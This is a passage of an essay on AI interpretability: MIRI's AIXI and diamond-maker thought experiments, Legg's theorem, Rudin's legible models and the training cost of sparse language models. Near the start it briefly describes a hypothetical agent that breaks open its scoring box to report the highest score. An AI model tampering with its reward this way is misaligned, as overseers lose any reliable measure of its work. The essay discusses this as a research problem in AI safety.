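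People understand every step of this procedure, but AIXI's content is as opaque as any neural network's. Each hypothesis *q* is an arbitrary program, which the agent uses only by running it and reading off the predicted reward. MIRI imagines a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A limited version of AIXI would become very good at answering if the box were unbreakable. Otherwise, the best plan would very likely be to open the box and make it report the highest score. In the calculation, that plan would appear only as a string of actions with a high predicted reward.

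No one can run the full version of Solomonoff's method either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable method can eventually predict every computable sequence. People can calculate better and better approximations to Solomonoff's predictions, but Sterkenburg observes that they must stop somewhere to predict anything. If they stop by a computable rule, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. MIRI's version considers only programs up to some limit of complexity, but a limit of 100 bits still leaves about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs.

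Sterkenburg also doubts that designers can learn much about good prediction from the theory. The guarantee requires only that every hypothesis start with some weight, so it does not depend on the theory's preference for short programs, which looks like a mathematical form of Occam's razor. If we swap the weights of the last two programs in the example, the predictor gets the sixth digit wrong, drops the faulty program and predicts perfectly from then on. Its loss limit rises from 3 bits to 6. Which programs count as short also depends on the programming language, and for a given sequence the choice of language can make any amount of difference.

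### Making diamond

To test whether people understand a problem in principle, MIRI imagined a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories. The programmer has to make it fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. MIRI held that nobody knew how to write this program, even with all that computing power.

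AIXI doesn't help, because it maximises a reward signal and diamond is not one. A person could press a reward button whenever diamond appeared, but the program would then maximise button presses. To pursue diamond itself, the program has to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and count the diamond in each predicted outcome. But if a hypothesis is just an arbitrary program, nothing in it marks which parts represent carbon atoms.

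Suppose programmers avoid this problem by giving the machine a model of the world as a list of atoms, each with its element and its bonds. Counting diamond is then easy. Later the machine discovers that a model with protons, neutrons and electrons predicts its observations better, and switches to it. The new model has no entry called "carbon", so the old counting rule finds no diamond. Someone has to tell the machine that a nucleus with six protons corresponds to the old "carbon" entry, or the machine has to work this out in a way that preserves the goal. MIRI reported a solution for a limited class of models, but not for the general case.

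The diamond-maker replaces the vague wish for an understandable AI with a specific requirement that a program can take a concept people chose, find it in a learned model they did not write, and keep finding it when the model changes. Meeting this requirement would not make the whole model comprehensible, since the code that locates carbon might itself be long and obscure, but it would be a large advance on entity 92852384. MIRI also suspected that a brute-force method for building models with several levels would be easier to scale down to real computers than Solomonoff's. It mentioned this in a footnote and did not estimate how much computation the method would need.

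### What MIRI meant to build

People who followed this work disagree about its purpose. Some say MIRI set out to build transparent agents from the mathematics of rational decision. A participant in a later forum discussion, who had co-written a paper on the different ways such research might be useful, said this was wrong. The participant said that building a reliable agent was a distant goal, as building rockets is for a student in a school physics class. By this account, the researchers first wanted to find out what they were confused about, and they gave up largely because progress was slow and language models arrived in the meantime.

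MIRI's own words fit the second account better, though not perfectly. In the 2015 post, MIRI says that the point of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms", and it expects the theory to be useful whatever form advanced AI takes. It also expects any highly reliable AI to need at least some parts that people build from the ground up for safety and transparency. So MIRI hoped for legible components, but it did not claim to have a design for a complete legible system or to know what building one would take. It was betting that people could find concepts that a later designer would need.

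### Dewey's odds and MIRI's replies

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funded MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he gave about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help researchers build AI that acts as intended if they had little other safety research to draw on, but lowered this to about 10% because he expected them to have other research. Taken at face value, the first two figures imply he thought the theory would very probably help if it applied, so he mainly doubted that it would apply.

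His main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system's reasoning had helped anyone explain, predict or fix a problem in a real system. The closest examples, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, had not been applicable, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work. He also thought that approximating the ideal might take too much computation or lose the properties that made it attractive. Even if one can describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the description may not show how the network works or when it will fail.

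Dewey also gave weight to the views of other experts. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and they saw little potential in the work for reducing risk. He admitted that expert opinion can mislead, because he thought highly of MIRI's decision theory even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

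Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied in the comments that AIXI had not influenced the field much because it combined ideas already in use. He considered the work of Shannon and Turing better examples of useful theory, along with probability theory, which helps people design and analyse systems that only roughly follow it. He worried about mistakes that look small early in a design. In the 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe.

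Another commenter compared the theory to temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "a process that requests a file will eventually get it". Programmers use temporal logic to check one difficult aspect of software in which many processes share data, and write the rest of the software in the usual way.

These are good answers to Dewey's demand for complete descriptions, but they also lower the goal. Probability theory has helped people build neural networks without making the networks understandable. A theory of intelligence that helped in the same way could be very valuable and still not produce a comprehensible program that matches them.

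Developments since 2017 have supported Dewey's view on applicability. A large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of the time, but the strongest systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. This doesn't settle whether another design was possible.

The commenters also discussed whether a comprehensible program could compete with opaque systems, but they made little progress. Paul Christiano, who worked on a rival approach to safety, described MIRI's traditional goal as breaking thought into explicit steps, such as one logical deduction or one adjustment to a hypothesis's probability. The resulting system would have to perform reasonably close to the level of opaque ones. Another commenter had the impression that MIRI expected fundamental insights to produce AI that was simply better, and said they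 had seen no good argument for this. Nobody in the thread offered a quantitative argument for it.

### Legg's theorem

In its post, MIRI presents Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as an ally. It reports that DeepMind's founders named the completion of his thesis, Legg (2008), as one of four signs that it was time to work on general AI. But two years before the thesis, Legg had proved a result that seems to count against any elegant and practical theory of intelligence.

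Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies programs that read the first digits of a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point, however late. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes the same guesses. The theorem states that there is a constant *c* such that, for every *n*, any predictor *p* that learns all sequences of complexity up to *n* satisfies

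K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the previous digit. The first digit is 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second digit is 0. The predictor then guesses 0, so the third digit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is extremely simple, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

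The same trick works on any predictor *p*. The opponent's program contains a copy of *p* and a few fixed instructions for running it and writing the opposite digit. If those instructions take *c* bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(*p*) + *c*. But if *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, because *p* gets every digit of it wrong. So K(*p*) + *c* > *n*, which gives the theorem. If *c* is 200, for example, a 10,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence of complexity 10,200 or less.

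Legg then shows that it is impossible to prove how powerful the most powerful predictors are. For any consistent formal system that can express the statement "*p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*", there is a number *m* beyond which no such statement has a proof, although many are true. Suppose there were a proof for some large *n*, such as a million. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found one for that *n*, then print the predictor *p*. This program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down, or about 20 bits for a million. The program would therefore be a very short description of *p*, which contradicts the first theorem, because that theorem requires the complexity of *p* to be close to a million bits. Legg estimates that *m* is around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

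He concludes that beyond a certain point the development of very general prediction algorithms must be mainly experimental. If that applied to AI in general, the findability claim would be seriously weakened.

### Why the theorem does not rule out legible designs

The theorem is about predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences constructed only to make them fail. Legg's paper also shows that if some program can reach the *n*th digit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all *n* beyond some point, then one fixed, short predictor can learn that sequence. Sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore practically impossible to compute. Apart from random noise, the text, images and measurements an AI handles probably come from much faster processes, so a predictor could fail on all of Legg's hard sequences without losing anything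 of practical value.

Complexity in this sense is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A thousand bits is 125 characters, less than two lines of print, and many far longer programs are easy to follow. Very short programs can also be hard to understand. A Turing machine (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) with five states fits in a table of ten entries, but mathematicians did not prove until 2024 how many steps the longest-running one that eventually stops will take.

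Legg proves that suitable predictors exist by describing one that people can understand. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side, and the number of them that will go on forever is built into it. Once that many programs have produced enough digits, it copies one that agrees with the data. Nearly all the predictor's complexity lies in the built-in number, whose meaning is easy to state, though there is no general method for calculating it. Legg's minimum of about *n* bits therefore doesn't rule out a predictor whose every part has a clear purpose.

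Finally, the theorem concerns the predictor's complexity before it has seen any data. A short program that looks for repeating blocks can learn a sequence that repeats a random block of a million digits, even though the sequence is far more complex than the program. Similarly, a few hundred lines of training code can turn a large body of text into weights. Legg's result is thus compatible with a short, legible learner becoming very capable, but it doesn't establish whether people could read what it had learned.

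The unprovability result is also limited in scope. It rules out proofs that a predictor learns everything up to a high complexity, but people can still prove that quicksort keeps every number in the list, or explain what each module of a large program does. People also find useful programs by testing them, as they do with neural networks, without proving that they are powerful. A designer who wanted a program to be both powerful and legible could test how well it performs and explain how its parts work.

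Computing time remains the largest obstacle. The short predictor that can learn every sequence that can be generated at a reasonable speed works by running all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, where *n* is the number of digits seen so far. After 50 digits, one prediction takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need roughly 160,000 years.

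## Small prediction problems where legible models match opaque ones

A predictor that runs every possible program is easy to describe but far too slow to use. For narrower jobs, such as predicting from a few facts whether someone will repay a loan, computers can already find programs that are readable, fast and accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. She thinks many researchers believe it and so never try to build a legible model.

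Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of late payments. On such data, she writes, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than simple ones once someone has prepared the data carefully. She allows that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box, but says she has never come across one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also limits the advice to high-stakes decisions, and gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes examples.

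### Predicting new charges in Florida

Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It uses 137 variables from a questionnaire, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, looked for a readable alternative. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. In seven of ten runs on different parts of the data, their program, CORELS, produced this list or a close variant:

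1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

On people left out of training, the lists from the ten runs were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as predicting a new charge. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points between test groups, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either method is better. Angelino and colleagues also report that their lists matched random forests, a standard method that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. None of these methods predicts very well. Always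 predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time, since 46% of the people faced a new charge.

CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

(share of training records misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.005, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the records, or about 31 of the 6,217 used for training. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, which gives 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and 211 million of four. It can skip most of them because rules added to the end of a list can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has a value of 0.350, and two opening rules already misclassify 34.5% of the records. Any list that starts with those two rules has a value of at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS discards all of those lists. According to Rudin, CORELS took under a minute to find the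 best list for the Florida data and prove that it was the best.

The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The tie with random forests is more relevant, because people find it hard to follow hundreds of voting trees. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) cites several other studies in which simple models predicted reoffending as well as standard black boxes did.

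A short rule list also has practical advantages that accuracy tests don't measure. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of their entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. The list also helps to explain why COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones, which had led journalists to accuse it of racial bias. The rule lists showed the same pattern. Angelino and colleagues point out that the lists use only age, sex and prior offences, and that the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and to have longer records. They say that people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the rules, but don't claim that the lists are fair.

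### Additive models and newer competitors

Rule lists give yes-or-no answers, but lenders usually want a score. An additive model calculates one as

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ),

where each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one input adds or subtracts. A loan officer could look at the curve for debt ratio and see exactly where the risk starts to climb. Explainable boosting machines, a popular modern version, learn these curves from data and can add a few terms for pairs of inputs, which people can still plot.

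In 2018 the credit-score company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. The organisers had not expected a legible model to be possible, but Rudin's team entered one, an additive model, and won a prize. Rudin, who had a stake in the result, reports that the legible models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

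Rudin also argues that legibility can improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the models, which helped them notice and correct errors in the records, and their most accurate models in the end were simple. But Rudin concedes that legible models often need more expert work and harder computation than black boxes, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them.

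Opaque methods for tables have improved since she wrote. In January 2025, researchers led from the University of Freiburg published TabPFN in *Nature*, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with some outcomes missing, it fills them in without further training. Its developers reported that on data sets of up to 10,000 rows it beat the previous best methods, including carefully tuned ones, by a wide margin on average. A legible model that tied with the best black box in 2018 might fall behind today. But the average doesn't show how much accuracy a legible model would lose on any one data set, and on some there may be very little room to improve on it.

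### The Rashomon set

Rudin offers a technical reason why accurate legible models might be common. For a given set of data, let *F* be all the models under consideration, *L*(*f*) the loss of model *f*, and *f*\* the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε },

or all the models whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

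Suppose there are a million possible models, of which 1,000 are simple enough to read. If 5% of all models are in the Rashomon set, and simple models are as likely to be in it as any others, the set should contain about 50 simple models. If only 0.01% of all models are in the set, the expected number of simple ones is 0.1, so the set probably contains none.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that simple models are as likely as other models to be accurate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared it to arguing that the NBA must have short players because it has many players. Teams select for ability, which tends to go with height, and selecting models for accuracy may likewise exclude the simple ones. Rudin presents the argument as a theory, says only that large Rashomon sets "probably" contain legible models, and warns that these may be hard to find.

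Noise in the outcome makes the argument more plausible. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, whatever the inputs. A model that would be wrong on a share *e* of cases without noise is then wrong on a share

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·*e*.

Suppose that, without noise, a complex model would be wrong on 2% of cases and a simple one on 12%. With ρ at 0.3, their error rates are 30.8% and 34.8%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four. If the margin ε is five points, the noise brings the simple model into the Rashomon set without improving it, by hiding most of the complex model's advantage in accuracy.

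This fits the Florida results. Whether someone faces a new charge within two years depends on many things that no questionnaire records, and even COMPAS's 137 variables didn't predict it measurably better than three did. Rudin suggests that similar scores from very different methods on the same data are a sign of a large Rashomon set. When the scores differ widely, there is less reason to expect a legible model to match the best one.

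### A test on speech sounds

Shah's broader objection was that Rudin's evidence comes from simple tasks with few inputs. He agreed that people should use legible models for those tasks, but did not think the result carried over to recognising images or speech, let alone to general AI. He took his example from *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), which trained neural networks to behave like small decision trees.

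Wu and colleagues' method, tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the network's loss during training. A program fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, then counts how many tests the tree applies to an input on average. This count doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient training can't use it directly. Instead, they trained a second, small network to estimate the count from the first network's weights, and used that estimate as the penalty.

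One of their tasks was to detect "stop" sounds, such as "b" and "g", in recordings of 630 speakers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen stop sound a higher score than a randomly chosen other sound. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The networks were recurrent, meaning they carried a summary of earlier sound from each moment to the next.

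| Model | AUC | Average questions in a tree that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.775 | 23 |
| Decision tree | 0.867 | 59 (its own) |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 0.890 | 52 |
| Hidden Markov model, 75 states | 0.925 | 71 |
| Recurrent network, 1 unit | 0.917 | 43 |
| Recurrent network, 75 units | 0.962 | 69 |
| The same network, strong tree penalty | 0.900 | 28 |
| The same network, stronger tree penalty | 0.708 | 17 |

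Shah gave the scores as about 0.95 for the network and 0.75 for the tree. The network's score is about right, but the tree in the table scored 0.867. The 0.75 may come from smaller trees, which the paper also plots. The gap is still large, since the tree ranks 13% of pairs wrongly, compared with 4% for the best network in the table. A typical prediction from the tree also involves 59 questions, too many for most people to follow comfortably.

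The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simplest models. The logistic regression has 27 weights, one for each of the 26 measurements of the sound at a given moment and one constant, so it doesn't use any earlier sound. A recurrent network with a single unit and only 86 weights scored 0.917, and a hidden Markov model, which also uses earlier sound, scored 0.925. Much of the network's lead over logistic regression may therefore come from memory, which designers could also build into a more legible model.

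The hospital data in the same paper are closer to what Rudin had in mind, with columns such as breathing rate and blood oxygen. The best recurrent network again did better at predicting which sepsis patients would die in hospital, with an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.702 for a decision tree and 0.698 for logistic regression. But this logistic regression also used only one hour's measurements at a time. Rudin would probably add columns for how each measurement had changed over the past day, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

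On the speech task, using the tree penalty to make the network resemble a tree of about 28 questions lowered the network's AUC by six points, and its AUC fell steeply as the trees got smaller. The tree was also an imperfect copy. It disagreed with the network on 15% of test cases in the version that Wu and colleagues checked, so someone who relied on the tree would regularly misunderstand what the network was doing. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) later let the network resemble a different small tree in each of several situations. This helps where a single tree fits badly, but people have to know in advance how to divide the problem into those situations.

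### Legible reasoning about pictures

Rudin agrees with Shah about much of this. She writes that the choice of method matters for images and speech because the data arrive as pixels and sound files, without meaningful columns. She still thinks legible models are possible there, and her main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of pictures.

During training, the network picks out typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then searches a new picture for parts that resemble these examples, gives each match a similarity score and adds up the weighted scores for each species. A user can see which parts of the picture counted towards "sparrow" and which training pictures they resembled. These comparisons are the calculation that produces the answer, unlike an explanation added after training. Rudin reports that such networks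 are harder to train but about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

This is an advance on a network that outputs only a label, but it makes just the last step legible. The similarity scores come from the earlier layers, which are those of an ordinary image network and just as opaque. If the network scores a patch of gravel as very similar to a sparrow's throat, the user can see the mistake but not what caused it.

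## What interpretable language models cost to train

Text, like pictures, has no meaningful columns, so a language model has to form its own features during training. Since late 2025, several teams have trained language models under constraints that keep some of those features readable, and have estimated how much extra compute the constraints require. Their estimates are the most direct evidence so far about the transparency tax, which is the compute a legible design needs divided by the compute an opaque one needs to reach the same loss. Some teams limit the connections between units, others limit how many units can be active at once, and one company routes the last step before the output through named concepts.

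### How dense networks pack their features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict missing tokens, usually the next one. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these lists and adds to their numbers in two steps. First, attention copies information from one token's list to another's. Then the MLP, a small, ordinary neural network, processes each token separately.

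Interpreting such a model by working out what each number and unit stands for mostly fails, because a typical unit is active for many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap.

Suppose a network must store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, a measurement along A's direction gives 1, and measurements along the other two give −0.5. A unit that ignores negative values will register only A. If A and B are both present, each measures only 0.5, because they partly cancel. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But all three features affect the first of the two numbers, so that number can't be interpreted by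 itself.

Longer lists of numbers have room for far more directions. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that fits about 4.2 million directions into 2,048 numbers. Any two of them overlap by less than 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the example above. The paper also cites theoretical work suggesting that an MLP could compute with roughly that many features. If real networks come near this limit, giving every feature its own unit would require enormously wider networks, which is a reason to expect readable models to cost more to train.

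Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, but a small experiment shows how it can arise. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model whose units mostly had a single meaning, then trained a narrower, dense MLP to imitate one of that model's MLPs. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 neurons of the original.

The usual tool for interpreting a dense network after training is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Korznikov and colleagues could test its accuracy because they knew which directions their model used. On average, the closest direction the autoencoder found was about 62 degrees away from the true one. A related tool, which learns to reproduce the MLP's computation instead of only its output, came within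 about 45 degrees. These are large errors for a method meant to recover the directions, and they are a good argument for making networks interpretable during training.

### Removing most of the weights

Gao and colleagues limit the network's connections by setting all but the largest weights in each part to zero after every training step. They tighten this limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a unit can't easily contribute to dozens of unrelated features.

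To find out whether this helps, the team looked for circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that each carry out one behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, a search procedure switched off as many units as it could, by freezing them at their average values, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. When the team instead switched off only the units in the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

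The clearest circuit decides whether to close a piece of text in the code with a single or a double quotation mark. It works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, whichever kind it is.
2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention unit uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the latest token.
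4. A positive signal raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative one raises that of a single mark.

Attention gives each earlier token a weight proportional to *e* raised to a matching score. To use invented numbers, if the opening mark scores 6 and ten other tokens score 0, the mark gets *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + 10), or about 98% of the weight. The unit then copies almost exactly +1 or −1. The circuit has 12 nodes (points where a unit reads or writes a number) and nine connections, and the researchers' diagram shows all of them.

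That fully explains one behaviour, but not the parts that produce it. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing quotation marks uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket-counting circuit from the same project have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers still understood this circuit well enough to predict a second failure, in which unmatched opening brackets in a code comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets. They traced three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple, but could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

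*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* gives a broader sample, without choosing a behaviour first. For each weight tested, a program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "at a word that directly follows a quotation mark". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage from zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. A rule counts as robust if it passes reliably on average over ten texts the language model has not read.

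In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights had a robust rule, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results. Far fewer weights passed on fresh text than on the text that the rules came from, where 37% passed in the first sparse model and 12–13% in the dense ones.

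Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to explain, but roughly 85–90% of the weights that have any effect still have no short, reliable rule. The paper's claim that a large fraction of weights can be explained includes weights that are zero. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. However, the test may be too strict for weights with tiny effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

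### Why sparse weights are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that training models with so few nonzero weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training dense ones. Part of the reason is that modern chips are built to multiply large, full blocks of numbers, and run little faster when most of the numbers are zero. The training program also calculates a gradient for every weight, including the ones it is about to set back to zero. And many neurons stop being active during training, so the compute used on them is wasted.

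Some of this inefficiency comes from fixable engineering problems. The researchers suggest better ways to revive dead neurons and specialized code for sparse arithmetic. But they still think sparse networks are "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks", so they consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

Their other doubts are about legibility. Making a model sparser improved its circuits but raised its loss. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Complex behaviour would also produce extremely large circuits, because the method explains everything at the level of single connections. They allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, a problem that cheaper compute would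 not solve.

The researchers think developers might get around the high compute demands of sparse models by keeping a dense model and training a sparse one next to it, with a translator between the two at every layer. In a test on the quotation-mark task, they changed the signal for "double" to "single" in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. If the method works more widely, developers could run the dense model, which needs less compute, and study the sparse one, which is easier to understand. The results are preliminary, and the researchers propose the method mainly for narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

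### Limiting how many features are active

The weights can stay dense if only a few features are active at a time. The ParityTransformer, which Mack and colleagues presented in July 2026, has a filter in front of every MLP. The filter compares a token's list of numbers with a large dictionary of directions and passes only the best matches to the MLP. The MLP's output therefore depends on a short list of features that people can inspect.

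Large dictionaries take up a lot of memory. Learning one for every layer would have enlarged the team's 1.3-billion-weight model to 4.5 billion weights, or to 14.2 billion with a more detailed dictionary, which was too much for their chips as configured. The team instead calculates each direction from the feature's number, so it doesn't have to be stored. For each entry in the direction, a fixed pattern selects some of the number's binary digits. The entry is positive if the selected digits contain an even number of 1s and negative otherwise. Feature 11, for example, is 1011 in binary, so a pattern that selects the first two digits (1 and 0) gives a negative entry, and one that selects the last two (1 and 1) gives a positive entry. To save more time, the filter first scores a set of top-level features and then only those linked to the best ones.

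The ParityTransformer's features get their meanings during training, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those meanings are. In a standard test of whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active, the ParityTransformer's features scored 0.796. Features that two kinds of autoencoder extracted from an ordinary dense model scored 0.859 and 0.891, so the ParityTransformer's were harder to interpret by this measure. The ParityTransformer was easier to control, because researchers could flip its answers in three well-studied tasks by changing fewer features. That fits its design, in which information can reach the MLP only through the filter.

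### Working out the ParityTransformer's tax

Mack and colleagues estimate that, at 1.3 billion weights, training the ParityTransformer takes 8–14 times as much compute as training a dense model. The main reason is that it needs more text. The ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.808, about 6.7 times the 3.0 billion that a dense model of the same shape needed to reach 2.828. Each token also takes longer to process. On the same four chips, the dense model processed 255,000 tokens a second and the ParityTransformer 209,000, a factor of 1.22. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 8.1.

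The other end of the range seems to come from a smaller model of about 200 million weights. It needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.47 times as long per token, for a total of 13.8 times the training time. A variant of the small model with a deeper dictionary almost exactly matched the loss of its dense counterpart (3.133 against 3.135), but ran at less than half the speed. The same calculation gives about 19 times the training time for this variant.

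Two model sizes don't settle whether the tax rises or falls with scale, because their dense baselines were trained so differently. The text ratio drops from 9.4 to 6.7 as the models grow, and the drop would be larger if the losses matched exactly, since the small ParityTransformer finished slightly behind its dense counterpart and the large one slightly ahead. But a common rule of thumb is that about twenty tokens per weight make the best use of compute, and the small dense model had about ten, while the large one had only a little over two. A smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss as the large one with less compute, so the true tax at that size is likely to be above 8.

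The ParityTransformer takes much less compute to run than a model with sparse weights. Its extra training text doesn't add to the compute needed to run it, and it processed text slower by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.1 in the team's training runs.

The filter is not applied to attention. The team tried a version with a filter in front of attention as well, which reached a similar loss but was harder to interpret. The weights inside each MLP are also dense, so a reader can list the features that go in but still has to work out how the MLP computes its output from them.

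### A formula for width and sparsity

The ParityTransformer was too expensive to train in dozens of versions. Korznikov and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, with five-layer models trained only on short children's stories, and could vary the settings systematically. Their Sparse Transformer, published in October 2026, lets only the *K* most active neurons in each MLP contribute and sets the others to zero. The width *M* is the number of neurons in an MLP divided by 256, the length of the residual stream. Across 35 models, the final loss closely followed

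*L* = 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015).

Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 therefore multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, the MLP has to be only 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as wide.

These models need more computation than a fully dense model with the same loss. The most closely studied version has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, of which eight are active for any token. A dense model with an eighth of that width has the same loss. The program still has to calculate the activations of all 8,192 neurons before it can pick eight, although it can in principle skip the rest when calculating the output. By a rough count, each layer needs three to six times as many operations as in the dense model. The filter in the ParityTransformer addresses this problem by searching its dictionary in stages.

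The sparse model's neurons were much easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from examples, then used the description to classify new examples. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached only 67% for a dense model with the same width as the sparse one, so the gain came mostly from sparsity rather than extra width.

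The circuits are small enough to follow. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that probability. Some are active for single words such as "for" and "something", some are active when a character is hungry, and others raise the probability of suitable verbs. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. But with all eleven switched off, the model kept about a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons also contribute to the prediction.

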